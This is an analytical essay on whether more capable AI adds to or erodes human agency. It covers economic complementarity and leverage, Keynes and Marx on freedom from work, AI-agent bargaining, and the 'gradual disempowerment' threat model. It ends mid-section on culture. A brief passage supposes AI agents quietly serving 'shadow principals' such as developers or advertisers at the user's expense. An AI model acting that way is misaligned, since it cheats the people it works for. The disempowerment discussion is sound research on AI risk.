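# Greater AI capability and human agency: complements or substitutes?

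## What it means for AI to add to or take away from human agency

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what more capable artificial intelligence (AI) will do to human agency, roughly people's ability to decide how they live and how their societies run. Some expect AI to free people from routines that the economy now imposes on them. Others expect AI systems, and the few people who own them, to come to hold so much of the knowledge and make so many of the decisions that most people lose their say, even if they grow richer. Both could happen in the same place.

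Suppose a town of 50,000 people hands its planning, accounts and deliveries to an AI system run by an outside company. The buses arrive on time, local taxes fall, and the working week drops from forty hours to twenty-five with no loss of pay. An accounts clerk spends her free afternoons restoring an old boat. Then the company publishes its next yearly plan, which includes closing the footbridge by the school. Parents protest, and the council, which residents still elect, votes to keep the bridge. The vote has no effect, because the contract gives the council no right to alter one part of the plan alone. Bus routes, budgets and delivery slots also depend on each other so much that no councillor can work out what else would have to change, and the planning office that could have done so shut years ago. The clerk has more time to use as she chooses, but neither she nor anyone else in the town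 can change the plan.

### Agency, influence and welfare

The clerk has gained *personal agency*, a person's capacity to form their own aims and act on them in their own life. But the town has lost *collective influence*, the power of people, alone or together, to change what economies, states and cultures do. Writers on AI often call both "agency". The economist Daron Acemoglu, in the abstract of a talk for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, defines agency as humans' ability to make decisions that shape their lives. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, ask whether people will keep the capacity to shape collective outcomes. They track this capacity through decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. The clerk therefore has more agency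 by Acemoglu's definition, even though the town has less by Moon and Boudreaux's.

Personal agency also comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) break agency into seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, choosing, planning, learning from results, and doing these things without outside control. They note that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, while humans form and revise their own end goals. So the clerk could finish her boat and still have lost some agency. If the AI system had suggested the boat, ordered the timber and scheduled every afternoon of sanding, she would have done little of the planning and even less of the choosing.

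Neither kind of say is the same as welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person. He argues that neither can be reduced to the other, because people have objectives besides their own well-being. *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Tanner Lectures, describes someone who fights successfully for a cause but sacrifices a great deal, perhaps even their life. That person has achieved much as an agent, with no matching gain in well-being.

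Sen's notion of agency is broader than personal agency because it covers whatever a person wants to bring about, including things outside their own life. How much of this agency people lose with their collective influence therefore depends on what they are trying to do. When the town's council loses control of the plan, a resident who wants only to restore boats loses little. But one who wants children from the poorer streets to have a safe way to school loses the means to achieve what she cares about most, even if she has plenty of free time.

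In other versions of the town, welfare, personal agency and collective influence change in different directions. If the AI system also chose the residents' meals, booked their check-ups and filled their evenings, they might live longer and feel content but form fewer aims of their own. Their welfare would then rise while their personal agency fell. If the residents instead cancelled the contract and ran the plan themselves, through a compulsory rota of evening committees, they could save the footbridge, but the clerk would have less time for her boat and the groceries would come late. Collective influence would rise, but personal agency and welfare would fall.

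Something like this happens in real populations. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on people who live without ordinary paid work. They conclude that state-provided jobs can sustain high well-being among citizens of the Gulf states but may also create a risky dependency. In 2001, most of those states employed over 60% of their national labour force in the public sector. Among spouses who live on a partner's income, well-being depended more on whether they had chosen the arrangement than on whether they worked. But the review also links financial dependence itself to a lower ability to leave an unsatisfactory relationship. Chan, Bales and colleagues selected studies by judgement rather than by a single systematic protocol, so the review is better evidence that comfort and dependence can coexist than of how often they do.

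In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that people could lose their collective agency without noticing, because the loss might feel like convenience or relief. He also says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, since he can now build apps and simulations that he never thought he could.

### Complements, substitutes and leverage

Economists ask a narrower question about how AI affects human work in production. An input is a *complement* to human work if more of it makes an extra hour of that work more valuable. It is a *substitute* if it can replace that work, so that more of it reduces the need for human effort.

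Before the AI system arrived, an extra hour of work by one of the town's van drivers delivered ten parcels. With better routes it now delivers fifteen, so AI complements driving. In the accounts office, an extra hour of human work used to clear twenty invoices that would otherwise have waited. The AI system now clears every invoice as it comes in, so an extra hour of human work clears none, and AI is a substitute for that work.

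Let output be *Y* = *F*(*L*, *A*), where *L* is hours of human work and *A* is the amount of AI. The marginal product of human work, ∂*F*/∂*L*, is the extra output from one more hour. AI is a complement where adding it raises that marginal product (∂²*F*/∂*L*∂*A* > 0) and a substitute where adding it lowers that marginal product (∂²*F*/∂*L*∂*A* < 0). Some economists instead use "substitute" for inputs that a firm can easily swap while keeping output the same. AI can be a close substitute for labour in that sense and still raise the marginal product of the remaining labour.

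Whether AI is a complement also depends on how much work there is to do. If the town sends only 1,200 parcels a day, better routing cuts the driving needed from 120 hours to 80, and any hours beyond that deliver nothing. The routing helps the drivers only if the town wants more parcels delivered.

People do not necessarily keep their agency when AI complements their work, because they can be productive and still be easy to do without. Their agency also depends on their *leverage*, which is what an organisation or state would lose if they withdrew their work, taxes or consent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes close to inferring agency directly from complementarity. It treats human augmentation, in which people use computing power directly to check what AI systems do, as a prerequisite for maintaining human agency, and it expects the result to be a "complementary equilibrium" instead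 of full economic displacement.

The drivers are an example of this gap. At first they work 120 hours a day and deliver all 1,200 parcels, so a strike stops everything. Then demand grows as customers start ordering groceries and hot meals too. The drivers still work 120 hours but now make fifteen deliveries an hour, or 1,800 a day, and self-driving vans make another 7,200 on their own. The marginal product of driving has risen by half, and wages may well have risen with it. But a strike would now stop only 1,800 of 9,000 deliveries, and the company could reduce that loss further by keeping a few spare vans. The share of deliveries that a walkout would stop, [*F*(*L*, *A*) − *F*(0, *A*)] / *F*(*L*, *A*), has fallen from 1 to 0.2, even though AI was a complement throughout.

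*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) tells a common story, in which AI at first complements labour and preserves some shared economic power, then becomes a form of capital that grows without wages or collective bargaining. But the drivers lose much of their bargaining power in the first stage, before AI has replaced any of them. The second stage also doesn't have to follow. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) argues that imperfect automation is no more a first step towards perfect automation than jumping halfway across a canyon is a first step towards jumping all the way.

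A person whose work complements AI can also lack personal agency at work. *Keeping the human in the machine* (NEXT, 2026) uses two terms from the writer Cory Doctorow. A "centaur" is a person whom a machine assists, and a "reverse-centaur" is a person who assists a machine. A driver who chooses her own stops with the help of a map is a centaur. If an AI system dictates her route, speed and breaks, she is a reverse-centaur, even if she delivers just as many parcels.

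People can also have leverage without producing anything, through their taxes or through a legal right to dismiss whoever is in charge. But they need the means to exercise such a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the formal freedom to vote but not the real one, because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. The town council is in a similar position, since it may vote on the footbridge but has nobody who can redraw the plan.

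### Organising people around efficiency

People have had leverage at work largely because economies could not run without them, and that same need explains much of what people dislike about work. Organising people around efficiency means arranging their lives so that each hour of labour yields as much output as possible. In the town before AI, the depot kept fixed hours because one late sorter left ten drivers waiting. Jobs were standardised so that a manager could replace one clerk with another. Supervisors counted parcels and invoices because they could not judge each person's work closely. The local school taught punctuality along with arithmetic, and issued certificates that an employer could read at a glance.

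According to the opinion piece *When Machines Paint, Humans Still Carry the Load*, early factory owners wanted fully automated lines but found that machines could not handle tasks requiring dexterity or judgement, so they put workers into the gaps as interchangeable parts. In an essay on AI and work, the Ethics Centre notes that trade unions, wider voting rights, and laws on working hours and safety also came with an economy built on human labour. It welcomes giving dirty, dangerous and dull work to machines, but expects the same pressure for efficiency to push people out of any task that an expert system does better, including well-paid professional work.

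Automation can free workers from a burden and also take away their bargaining power. If a depot no longer needs sorters at six in the morning, they don't have to get up at five, but the depot also no longer has to bargain with them.

### The two claims and the evidence for them

One claim is that by automating calculation, coordination and production, AI could free societies from having to organise people around efficiency. John Maynard Keynes made the best-known early version of this claim in 1930. Skidelsky (2024) recounts in *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?* that Keynes calculated his generation's grandchildren would need to work only three hours a day to get all they needed for a good life.

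The rival claim is that knowledge and decision-making could become so concentrated that most people lose influence, even while they grow richer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) names this process, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Skidelsky raises a similar concern about Keynes in his presentation for the Miami Book Fair (2024). He says that Keynes ignored distribution, and therefore power, and assumed that the gains from efficiency would reach everyone.

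The first claim is mostly about personal agency and the second about collective influence, so they do not directly contradict each other. Their defenders disagree about whether personal agency can last without collective influence. The clerk's free afternoons depend on a plan that she cannot change. If next year's plan brings back the forty-hour week, she cannot threaten to strike, and the council cannot help her. A defender of the first claim can answer that free time helps people gain political influence, because residents with spare afternoons can learn how the plan works, organise, and demand a contract that they can amend. A defender of the second can reply that the company may have little to lose by refusing.

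Nobody has observed the future these claims describe, and every kind of evidence about it has gaps. With a formal model, an economist can work out what would happen to wages or power under certain assumptions and find which assumption the result depends on, but needs other evidence to learn whether that assumption is true. Historians can trace what people did with the time that earlier machines saved, and how governments treated citizens whose taxes they did not need. But those machines still needed people to run them, and Chan and colleagues say that none of the populations in their review is a direct analogue for any specific future. Researchers can isolate the effect of AI help or cash by assigning it at random in an experiment, but only for a limited time and in an economy that still depends on human work. Surveys are the most direct way to learn what people want, but the answers can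 be distorted by what Sen called adaptive preferences. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains, people can grow so used to deprivation or injustice that they say they are satisfied, so the clerk could say she was content and still have lost something. Records of use, such as logs of conversations with AI systems, don't rely on self-reports. Researchers can use them to see which tasks and decisions people actually hand over, at least among those who use the systems available now.

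## The argument that automation could free people from being organised for efficiency

The hopeful claim about AI rests on a view of why societies organise people around efficiency at all. Its defenders seldom set out the reasoning in full, but it needs four premises:

1. Societies fit people to productive roles because goods are scarce and because firms and states compete with one another.
2. Machines can take over those roles.
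3. Once machines fill the roles, scarcity and rivalry give nobody a reason to fit people to them.
4. Societies give up a practice once the reason for it has gone.

If all four are true, capable enough machines would free people from this kind of organisation. The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but it matters because a practice can continue after the reason for it has gone. Even after machines have taken over the sorting in the town's depot, a manager who likes an early start may still make the remaining staff start early unless somebody can overrule him.

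### Aristotle, Marx and Keynes

Aristotle stated the third premise in *Politics* around 350 BC. He wrote that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre without a hand to guide them, "chief workmen would not want servants ...". He was explaining why, in his view, a household needs slaves to do what its tools cannot do alone, not predicting that such tools would exist.

Aristotle's defence of slavery also shows how the fourth premise can fail. He held that some people were slaves by nature and were better off under a master. Anyone who believes that has a reason to keep slaves even if looms run by themselves. Aristotle also pointed out that a shuttle makes cloth, whereas a slave helps his master to live, so automatic looms would not do a household slave's work.

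In *Capital*, volume III, Marx argues that people will have to work to meet their needs under any economic system, and that their wants grow as societies develop, although their power to satisfy them grows too. People enter what he calls the realm of freedom, where they develop their powers as an end in itself, only beyond this necessary work. He therefore calls a shorter working day its "basic prerequisite". In Marx's version, machines have to take over only enough of the work to give people a good part of the day to themselves, rather than every role.

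In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes reckoned that capital growing by 2% a year would multiply more than sevenfold in a century, and that technical efficiency was improving by over 1% a year. He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, and that the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. He thought people would still need some work to feel content, so he proposed sharing what was left in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

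Besides shorter hours, Keynes expected people to gain the freedom to discard unjust customs and economic practices. He thought societies put up with these because they help to accumulate capital, which would come to matter less. His view comes close to combining the third and fourth premises. But he also dreaded the change, because people had been trained too long "to strive and not to enjoy". He pointed to the rich of his day, most of whom he thought had failed to make anything of their freedom. He therefore did not expect free time to bring personal agency automatically.

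### Automating calculation

Much office work consists of turning untidy facts into entries that somebody else can add up. Suppose a council's benefits office gives every applicant the same form with twelve boxes, because a clerk who handles forty cases a day has no time to read a full account of each applicant's life. No box describes a man who drives a van three days a week and looks after his mother on the others, so he ticks "part-time employee" and misses a carer's payment. If an AI system could read a letter from him and work out what the council owes him, the office would no longer need the form, and he would no longer have to fit his life into its categories.

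Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects AI to bring about this kind of change. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He borrows James C. Scott's point in *Seeing Like a State* that central authorities use crude categories that miss local knowledge, and he thinks AI could give governments a far more detailed picture. Companies use crude categories too. In one of his examples, an airline that cannot tell a life-threatening peanut allergy from a mild one applies the same inflexible rule to everybody.

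Standard forms also protect people. An applicant who can read the rule can tell whether the office has broken it, and two applicants in the same position can compare the answers they receive. If an AI system judges each letter on its own merits, the van driver may get his payment but be unable to find out why his neighbour got more.

Managers also calculate when they decide who works when and whether someone is working hard enough. Better calculation could let them drop blunt measures such as parcel counts, but it could also let them watch people more closely. *AI, automation and the lightening of work* (Spencer, 2024) summarises the evidence on monitoring from *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They argue that AI monitoring lets firms get the same effort for lower wages, and cite Amazon warehouses where it has harmed workers' physical and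 mental health. In such warehouses, a machine has taken over the supervisor's role, and workers have to fit their own roles more exactly than before.

People disagree about how much of this office work machines can take over completely. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that an automation tool must be nearly flawless to be useful, while a tool that assists an expert need not be. For example, a spreadsheet that made up figures would be unacceptable, but a doctor can use an adviser that is sometimes wrong. They conclude that AI will more often be better at helping people who exercise judgement than at replacing them. That conclusion depends on how reliable AI systems become and how many mistakes employers will accept in return for a smaller wage bill.

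### Automating coordination

The economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could in principle arrange all production through contracts with one another. His answer was that using a market has *transaction costs*. In *The Firm, the Market and the Law*, Coase (1988) lists these as the costs of finding someone to deal with, telling them the terms, bargaining, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. A firm organises work itself when that costs less than buying it on the market, and it stops growing when the two costs become equal.

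Transaction costs therefore help to explain why the town's drivers keep fixed hours. The depot could bargain with each of them every morning, but it is cheaper to employ them and write a rota. In *The Coasean singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, to reduce these costs dramatically. Obadia (2026) bases a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA on the same prospect. If so, a driver's agent might sell her work on Tuesday morning to whichever firm wanted it most, and she could keep Wednesday for herself.

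But AI could also make it cheaper to organise work inside firms. Say it costs the depot £12 to arrange one driver's morning by contract and £8 by rota. If AI cuts these costs to £2 and £1, the depot will keep the rota. It will switch to contracts only if they become cheaper. Flexible coordination can also make workers' lives less flexible. Spencer gives the example of Starbucks, which used scheduling software to reduce labour costs while its workers lost some control over their work.

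Krier wants AI agents to make bargaining easy enough to settle conflicts that governments now settle with blanket rules. He starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather the local knowledge scattered among individuals. In his proposal, each person has an agent that uses their preferences to bargain with other people's agents in the background. A delivery lorry's agent might pay a "clean air fee" to use a street where a child has asthma, or else choose another route. If a neighbour went into labour, everyone's agents would drop the price so that she could get to hospital.

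The accounts clerk wants to sand her boat on Tuesday afternoons, when the nurse next door is asleep after a night shift. The sanding is worth £30 to the clerk, and the sleep is worth £50 to the nurse. If the clerk has a right to make noise, the nurse could pay her £40 to stop, and each would be £10 better off. But an awkward conversation every week might leave each of them £15 worse off in time and bad feeling, which is more than either would gain. AI agents acting for them could make the deal for a few pence. On Saturdays, when the nurse is awake and would pay only £5 to avoid the noise, the agents would let the sanding go ahead. A ban on power tools would stop it on both days, while having no rule would allow it on both.

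If the nurse instead has a right to quiet, the clerk won't sand on Tuesdays, because she would have to pay at least £50 for something worth £30 to her. On Saturdays she can sand if she pays the nurse at least £5. So the clerk sands on the same afternoons under either right, but different people pay.

This changes if the nurse is short of money. Suppose she can offer at most £20 for a quiet Tuesday, though she would still refuse anything under £50 to give up a right to it. She then keeps her sleep if she has a right to quiet, but loses it if the clerk has a right to make noise. Krier accepts that starting rights and wealth affect the outcome in this way. He treats the choice of starting rights as a constitutional one for democratic politics, and proposes equal votes in place of money for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. He also suggests public vouchers for AI agents, which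 would give the nurse a better negotiator but no more money to offer. His alternative, giving everyone a basic allocation of "agent wealth" to spend, might help with that.

Disputes with many parties are harder. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, any one of them can hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept and software turns the entries into a single offer at a common price. He argues that inflating an entry only risks losing the deal, but if everyone has to agree, it can also raise the price. Suppose three owners would accept £10,000, £12,000 and £20,000. The lowest common price that satisfies all of them is £20,000 each, so the third owner sets it. He gains by entering £25,000 if the developer is willing to pay each owner that much. Krier also proposes a recurring fee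 that rises with the price an owner claims, which would do more to discourage inflated entries.

Agents also have to know what people want. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a theoretical result by Annie Liang about markets that match people with one another. When personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person works better than searching through infinitely many AI representations of people, because the errors in the representations outweigh the benefit of a wider search. An agent can probably learn how much the nurse values a quiet afternoon, but it may do much worse at choosing her a colleague or a partner.

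### Automating production

Machines that grow food and build homes would reduce what Marx calls *necessary labour*, the part of the working day that covers workers' own needs. The rest is *surplus labour*. He thinks some surplus labour must always remain, to insure against accidents and let production grow. In a capitalist economy, the surplus goes to the owners of capital.

In one of Marx's examples, workers do nine hours of necessary labour and three of surplus labour, which makes a twelve-hour day. In another, they do three hours of each, which makes a six-hour day. If automation moved a workplace from the first case to the second, workers would go home six hours earlier and the owners would still get three hours of surplus labour. But the owners could instead keep the twelve-hour day and take nine hours of surplus labour. Law, bargaining and ownership determine whether workers get the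 shorter day that better machines make possible. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off took most of the productivity gains made since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling.

Even cheap necessities have to be paid for. If the price of a week's food falls from £50 to £5, someone with no wage still has to get £5 from somewhere, and whoever provides it may attach conditions.

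People also can't always share the remaining work as Keynes hoped. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, so a town could easily divide that job into short shifts. A controller needs two to four years of college-level training and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. If most of the remaining work requires that much training, a few people may work long hours while everyone else has no work.

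Sometimes a machine seems to take over work that people still do. Spencer recounts that Acemoglu and Johnson make this point about self-service checkouts, which shift the cashier's work to customers. They call such automation "so-so" because it replaces workers without making production much more efficient.

### Better jobs or less work

Acemoglu and Johnson want developers and governments to steer AI towards complementing workers. In their 2026 paper with the economist David Autor, they define "pro-worker" technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first directs untrained people step by step, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's skill. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose faults and learn faster, and completes their paperwork. The third trains mechanics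 in spacecraft maintenance, a growing field with too few experts.

Acemoglu and colleagues classify only technologies that create new tasks, like the spacecraft tool, as unambiguously pro-worker. The diagnostic assistant could hurt experienced mechanics by letting novices compete with them. To show how much new tasks matter, Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. They think firms underinvest in pro-worker tools because automating expertise looks more profitable.

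The economist Joshua Gans objects that the paper leaves the term "pro-worker AI" unclear. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that the effects of technology on jobs come from millions of business decisions that no plan in Washington can direct. The diagnostic assistant supports some of this criticism, since whether it helps depends on the mechanic and on how airlines use it. But a government doesn't need to predict every effect to stop favouring automation in its tax code, one of the policies Acemoglu and colleagues consider.

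Spencer objects that Acemoglu and Johnson aim to preserve work when they could also aim to reduce it. *Power and Progress* defends paid work partly because people gain status and meaning from contributing to society. It rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as "defeatist". Spencer agrees that work can be meaningful and criticises Keynes for missing this. But he points out that work can also degrade people, and the book never proposes shorter hours. In his view, AI should both shorten work and improve it, and even so-so automation might be worth having if it relieved people of drudgery.

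Spencer has the stronger argument for someone who wants to stop being organised for efficiency. A diagnostic assistant may make a mechanic's job more interesting, but she still works to the airline's timetable. Acemoglu and Johnson are stronger on bargaining power, because an airline that needs her expertise has to listen to her. Spencer's own account of Keynes supports them, since he reads Keynes as expecting full employment to give workers and their unions the power to win shorter hours. So workers may have to win a short week while employers still need them. For the longer run, Spencer proposes that workers own productive assets and direct the AI themselves, though he expects the present owners to resist.

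### Superagency

Hoffman and Beato (2025) make the most optimistic case for individual AI tools in *Superagency*. Reid Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn. They expect that when enough people are empowered by AI, the effects will compound through society and benefit even people who don't use it, which they call "superagency". They want developers to design AI for human agency, and regulators to learn from wide use before writing strict rules. They compare AI to GPS, which gives drivers directions to a destination they choose. They also argue that the printing press, the power loom and the car ended up extending human agency, although people resisted them.

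Some benefits do compound in this way. If the clerk uses AI to write clearer instructions for restoring a boat, everyone who reads them gains. In a contest, though, one person's advantage can cancel out another's. A reader of Krier's essay points out that people can already send customised job applications trivially with AI, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) warns that online platforms may face a surge of activity from agents that cost almost nothing to run. When every applicant has the tool, it gives none of them an advantage, and an employer who used to receive fifty letters may receive two thousand.

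The historical examples are also less reassuring than they look because an AI system, unlike a printing press, can decide what to print. *Superagency* proposes designing for human agency to address that risk, but a company may prefer a design that makes decisions for its workers. Good personal tools also do not give people authority. With the right AI, the clerk might work out how to save the footbridge by the school, but the town's contract would still prevent the council from doing it.

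### Rivalry after scarcity

Keynes assumed "no important wars" when he predicted an end to the economic problem. But firms and states may keep competing even after everyone has enough to eat, and a competitor that still benefits from its people's work can beat one that sends them home. Suppose two delivery firms own identical machines, and one closes its offices at noon. If the afternoon's human work adds 5% to output at little cost, the firm that stays open can undercut the other, so noon closing won't last.

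A defender of the argument can reply that this objection holds only while people add something. If machines already do everything better and more cheaply, keeping staff at work raises a firm's costs without raising its output. Competition would then push firms and states to organise their machines tightly, but would give them no reason to organise people that way.

The reply is good where AI has replaced human work, but it fails where AI complements human work, because competitors then have more reason to want each extra hour of labour. AI that keeps workers valuable therefore also keeps up the pressure to organise them for efficiency. Competitors could still agree to shorten everyone's hours. A state can enforce such a limit on firms, but no higher authority can reliably enforce one on rival states.

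### Status goods

Keynes also distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by having more than others. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable. If a town has ten houses by the river, it will still have ten after AI has made everyone twice as rich, and people may keep working long hours to outbid each other for them. Keynes expected morals to change and people to see the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity".

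One reply doesn't depend on better morals. If human work earns little, working extra hours won't help anyone buy a house by the river. Those houses will go to people who own machines or inherit money, and everyone else will have to look for status elsewhere, such as in a choir, a boatyard or the council. They may compete fiercely there, but nobody will have to standardise their lives to raise output.

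The reply is weaker if jobs become status goods. Spencer quotes Acemoglu's worry about a society in which a few people enjoy the prestige and challenges of work while many stay at home. Parents in such a society might push their children from the age of five to collect certificates for jobs that hardly any of them would get.

### Control of the machines

In his sentence about shuttles, Aristotle considers what masters would want, but not what would happen to people no master wanted any more, or who would own the shuttles. Marx saw this gap more clearly than Keynes did. He held that people are free in necessary work only if the producers regulate it together, under their "common control". The clerk has her short working week, but the company controls the plan, so she has only part of the freedom Marx had in mind.

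AI agents might not give the clerk control either. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser. If the developer of the clerk's agent earned a fee on every completed deal, the agent might accept £35 for her quiet Tuesday when the nurse would have paid £45. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents, since users can switch easily. But the clerk would need to notice the lost £10 to have a reason to switch, and Stocker and Lehr expect users to remain less well informed than the shadow principals.

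Krier also acknowledges a problem that Acemoglu has called the political Coase theorem. People who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. Krier proposes public records of deals and automated audits of government. These would make abuse easier to see, but someone would still need the power to act on the findings.

The best reply is still that people can spend their free afternoons on politics, and they could also own shares in the machines. Aristotle observed that masters who were free from toil left their households to stewards and took up "philosophy or politics". But those masters already had the standing to take part in government. Free time does not give people a vote that can change the plan, though it is useful to those who have one.

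### The premises that need evidence

Whether machines will take over enough of the roles is partly an empirical question. It depends on which human work remains, how much expertise that work takes, and whether an extra hour of it still helps one competitor beat another. Krier's version of the argument also depends on AI agents being able to learn what people want without distorting it.

Keynes's forecast provides the simplest test of whether societies drop a practice once they are rich enough to do so, because he named a number of hours and a date that can be checked against the record of working time. Trials that give people cash can help to answer the separate question of whether people with fewer economic worries go on to form and pursue their own aims. The argument also needs evidence that people can keep a say in how the machines are run when those who own or govern the machines no longer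 depend on people's work.

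## The argument that most people could lose influence

People may keep their votes, unions and bank accounts but have little influence through them. Kulveit and colleagues published this argument about gradual disempowerment in January 2025 and presented a shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They trace the loss of influence to ordinary decisions by firms, governments and individuals. They call the risk existential because humanity could permanently lose the ability to shape its own future. They think this could plausibly end in extinction, but would consider it a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

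### Six claims

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human wants fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them serving human wants. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and the systems also cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI makes the systems less dependent on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
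4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

*Explicit control* is deliberate steering, such as voting, striking, regulating or choosing what to buy. *Implicit control* is the influence that human needs have on a system because the system cannot run without people. For example, a bakery might open next to a depot without anyone in the town voting for it, because the depot's drivers have wages and want breakfast. The drivers have wages because the depot could not run without them.

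Explicit control often works only because implicit control supports it. The drivers' strike lost most of its force once self-driving vans made most of the deliveries, and a boycott can weaken in the same way. Suppose a company sells £10 million of goods a year, £9 million of it to households. If a boycott cuts its household sales by a third, it loses £3 million, or 30% of its total sales. Years later, the company sells £100 million of goods a year, but households still buy only £9 million of it and firms run by AI systems buy the rest. The same boycott would still cost it £3 million, which is now 3% of its total sales.

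Votes depend less directly on implicit control. When a council orders a company to reopen a footbridge, clerks, police officers and judges carry out the order. A government that ignored elections might face resignations, unpaid taxes and protests. If AI systems did the clerks' and officers' work and AI companies paid the taxes, a government would lose less by ignoring a vote, even though the vote would still be legally binding.

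Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, since most no longer work, yet politicians compete for their votes. A defender of the argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and under a state that still needs those workers. Nobody knows how well voting rights would hold up if hardly anyone worked, because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, no society has ever run without human participation. The lack of such a case makes implicit control easy to overlook, and also makes it hard to show how much of people's influence depends on that control.

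### The economy

Competition is the most obvious reason for firms to replace people. If a rival lets an AI system choose suppliers and set prices in seconds, a firm whose managers check every decision will be slower and may lose customers. Checking may catch real mistakes, but the firm can afford it only if it saves more money than it costs.

Firms can also copy AI labour. Training a second good accountant takes years, but a firm can run a second copy of an AI accountant for the price of the computing power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens to people whom the economy no longer needs, Drago and Laine (2025) add that copying would make it easier for investors to obtain talent. Investors can easily buy factories, but talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often committed to their own projects. An investor who could run a thousand copies of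 an excellent AI researcher would not have to find or persuade such people.

Kulveit and colleagues also note that governments regulate human labour heavily, with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI works in what they call a "regulatory vacuum". That phrase is too strong, since both the European Union and China have binding rules on AI. But those rules include nothing like a payroll tax on AI's work. If a clerk earns £30,000 and costs her employer £34,000 after contributions, the employer will choose an AI system that costs £32,000 over her, even though it costs more than her wage.

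People may also stop investing in skills that AI cannot yet replace. Suppose a bookkeeping course costs £20,000 and raises a trainee's pay by £4,000 a year, so it takes five years to pay for itself. If she expects AI to take over bookkeeping in three years, she will not enrol. When enough trainees reason this way, firms run short of bookkeepers and turn to AI sooner. This can happen even if the trainees' forecast was wrong.

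Most households get their money from wages, so if labour's share of income falls, they also lose influence as customers. Economists have modelled such a fall in detail. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. They expect that as this share shrinks, firms will produce less for people and more for AI-run businesses.

### The state

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes wages gains when people are educated, healthy and willing to work. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have less reason to care whether people were. Writers on oil-funded states have long made a similar argument about oil revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much states come to rely on revenue from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue on average in the mostly rich countries of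 the OECD.

Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and if a government treats them or their families badly enough, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would weaken this check, and might let a state stop a protest before it began. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI armies would make coups easier. A coup would need fewer people to cooperate, but a government could also write into the software who may give which orders.

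*Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a study by MacInnes and colleagues of competition between states, illustrates how weapons can affect ordinary people's power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. States could later arm much larger armies with iron, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI weapons could concentrate power as bronze did if only a few governments or companies controlled them.

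Officials bend rules that they think absurd. A benefits clerk might give a van driver his carer's payment even though he ticked the wrong box on the form. But a prejudiced clerk could use the same discretion to refuse him. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an AI-run state might have less corruption, less crime and better services. It would also have fewer people who could refuse an unlawful order. A ruler may find that attractive, because AI systems that stay under control don't build rival power bases.

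### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as things that compete to spread, with people as their hosts. A recipe spreads because it feeds people. A cruel creed can also spread, through fear or force, but if it ruins the community that holds it, it tends to disappear with it. This puts a rough limit on how much harm an idea can do and still survive.

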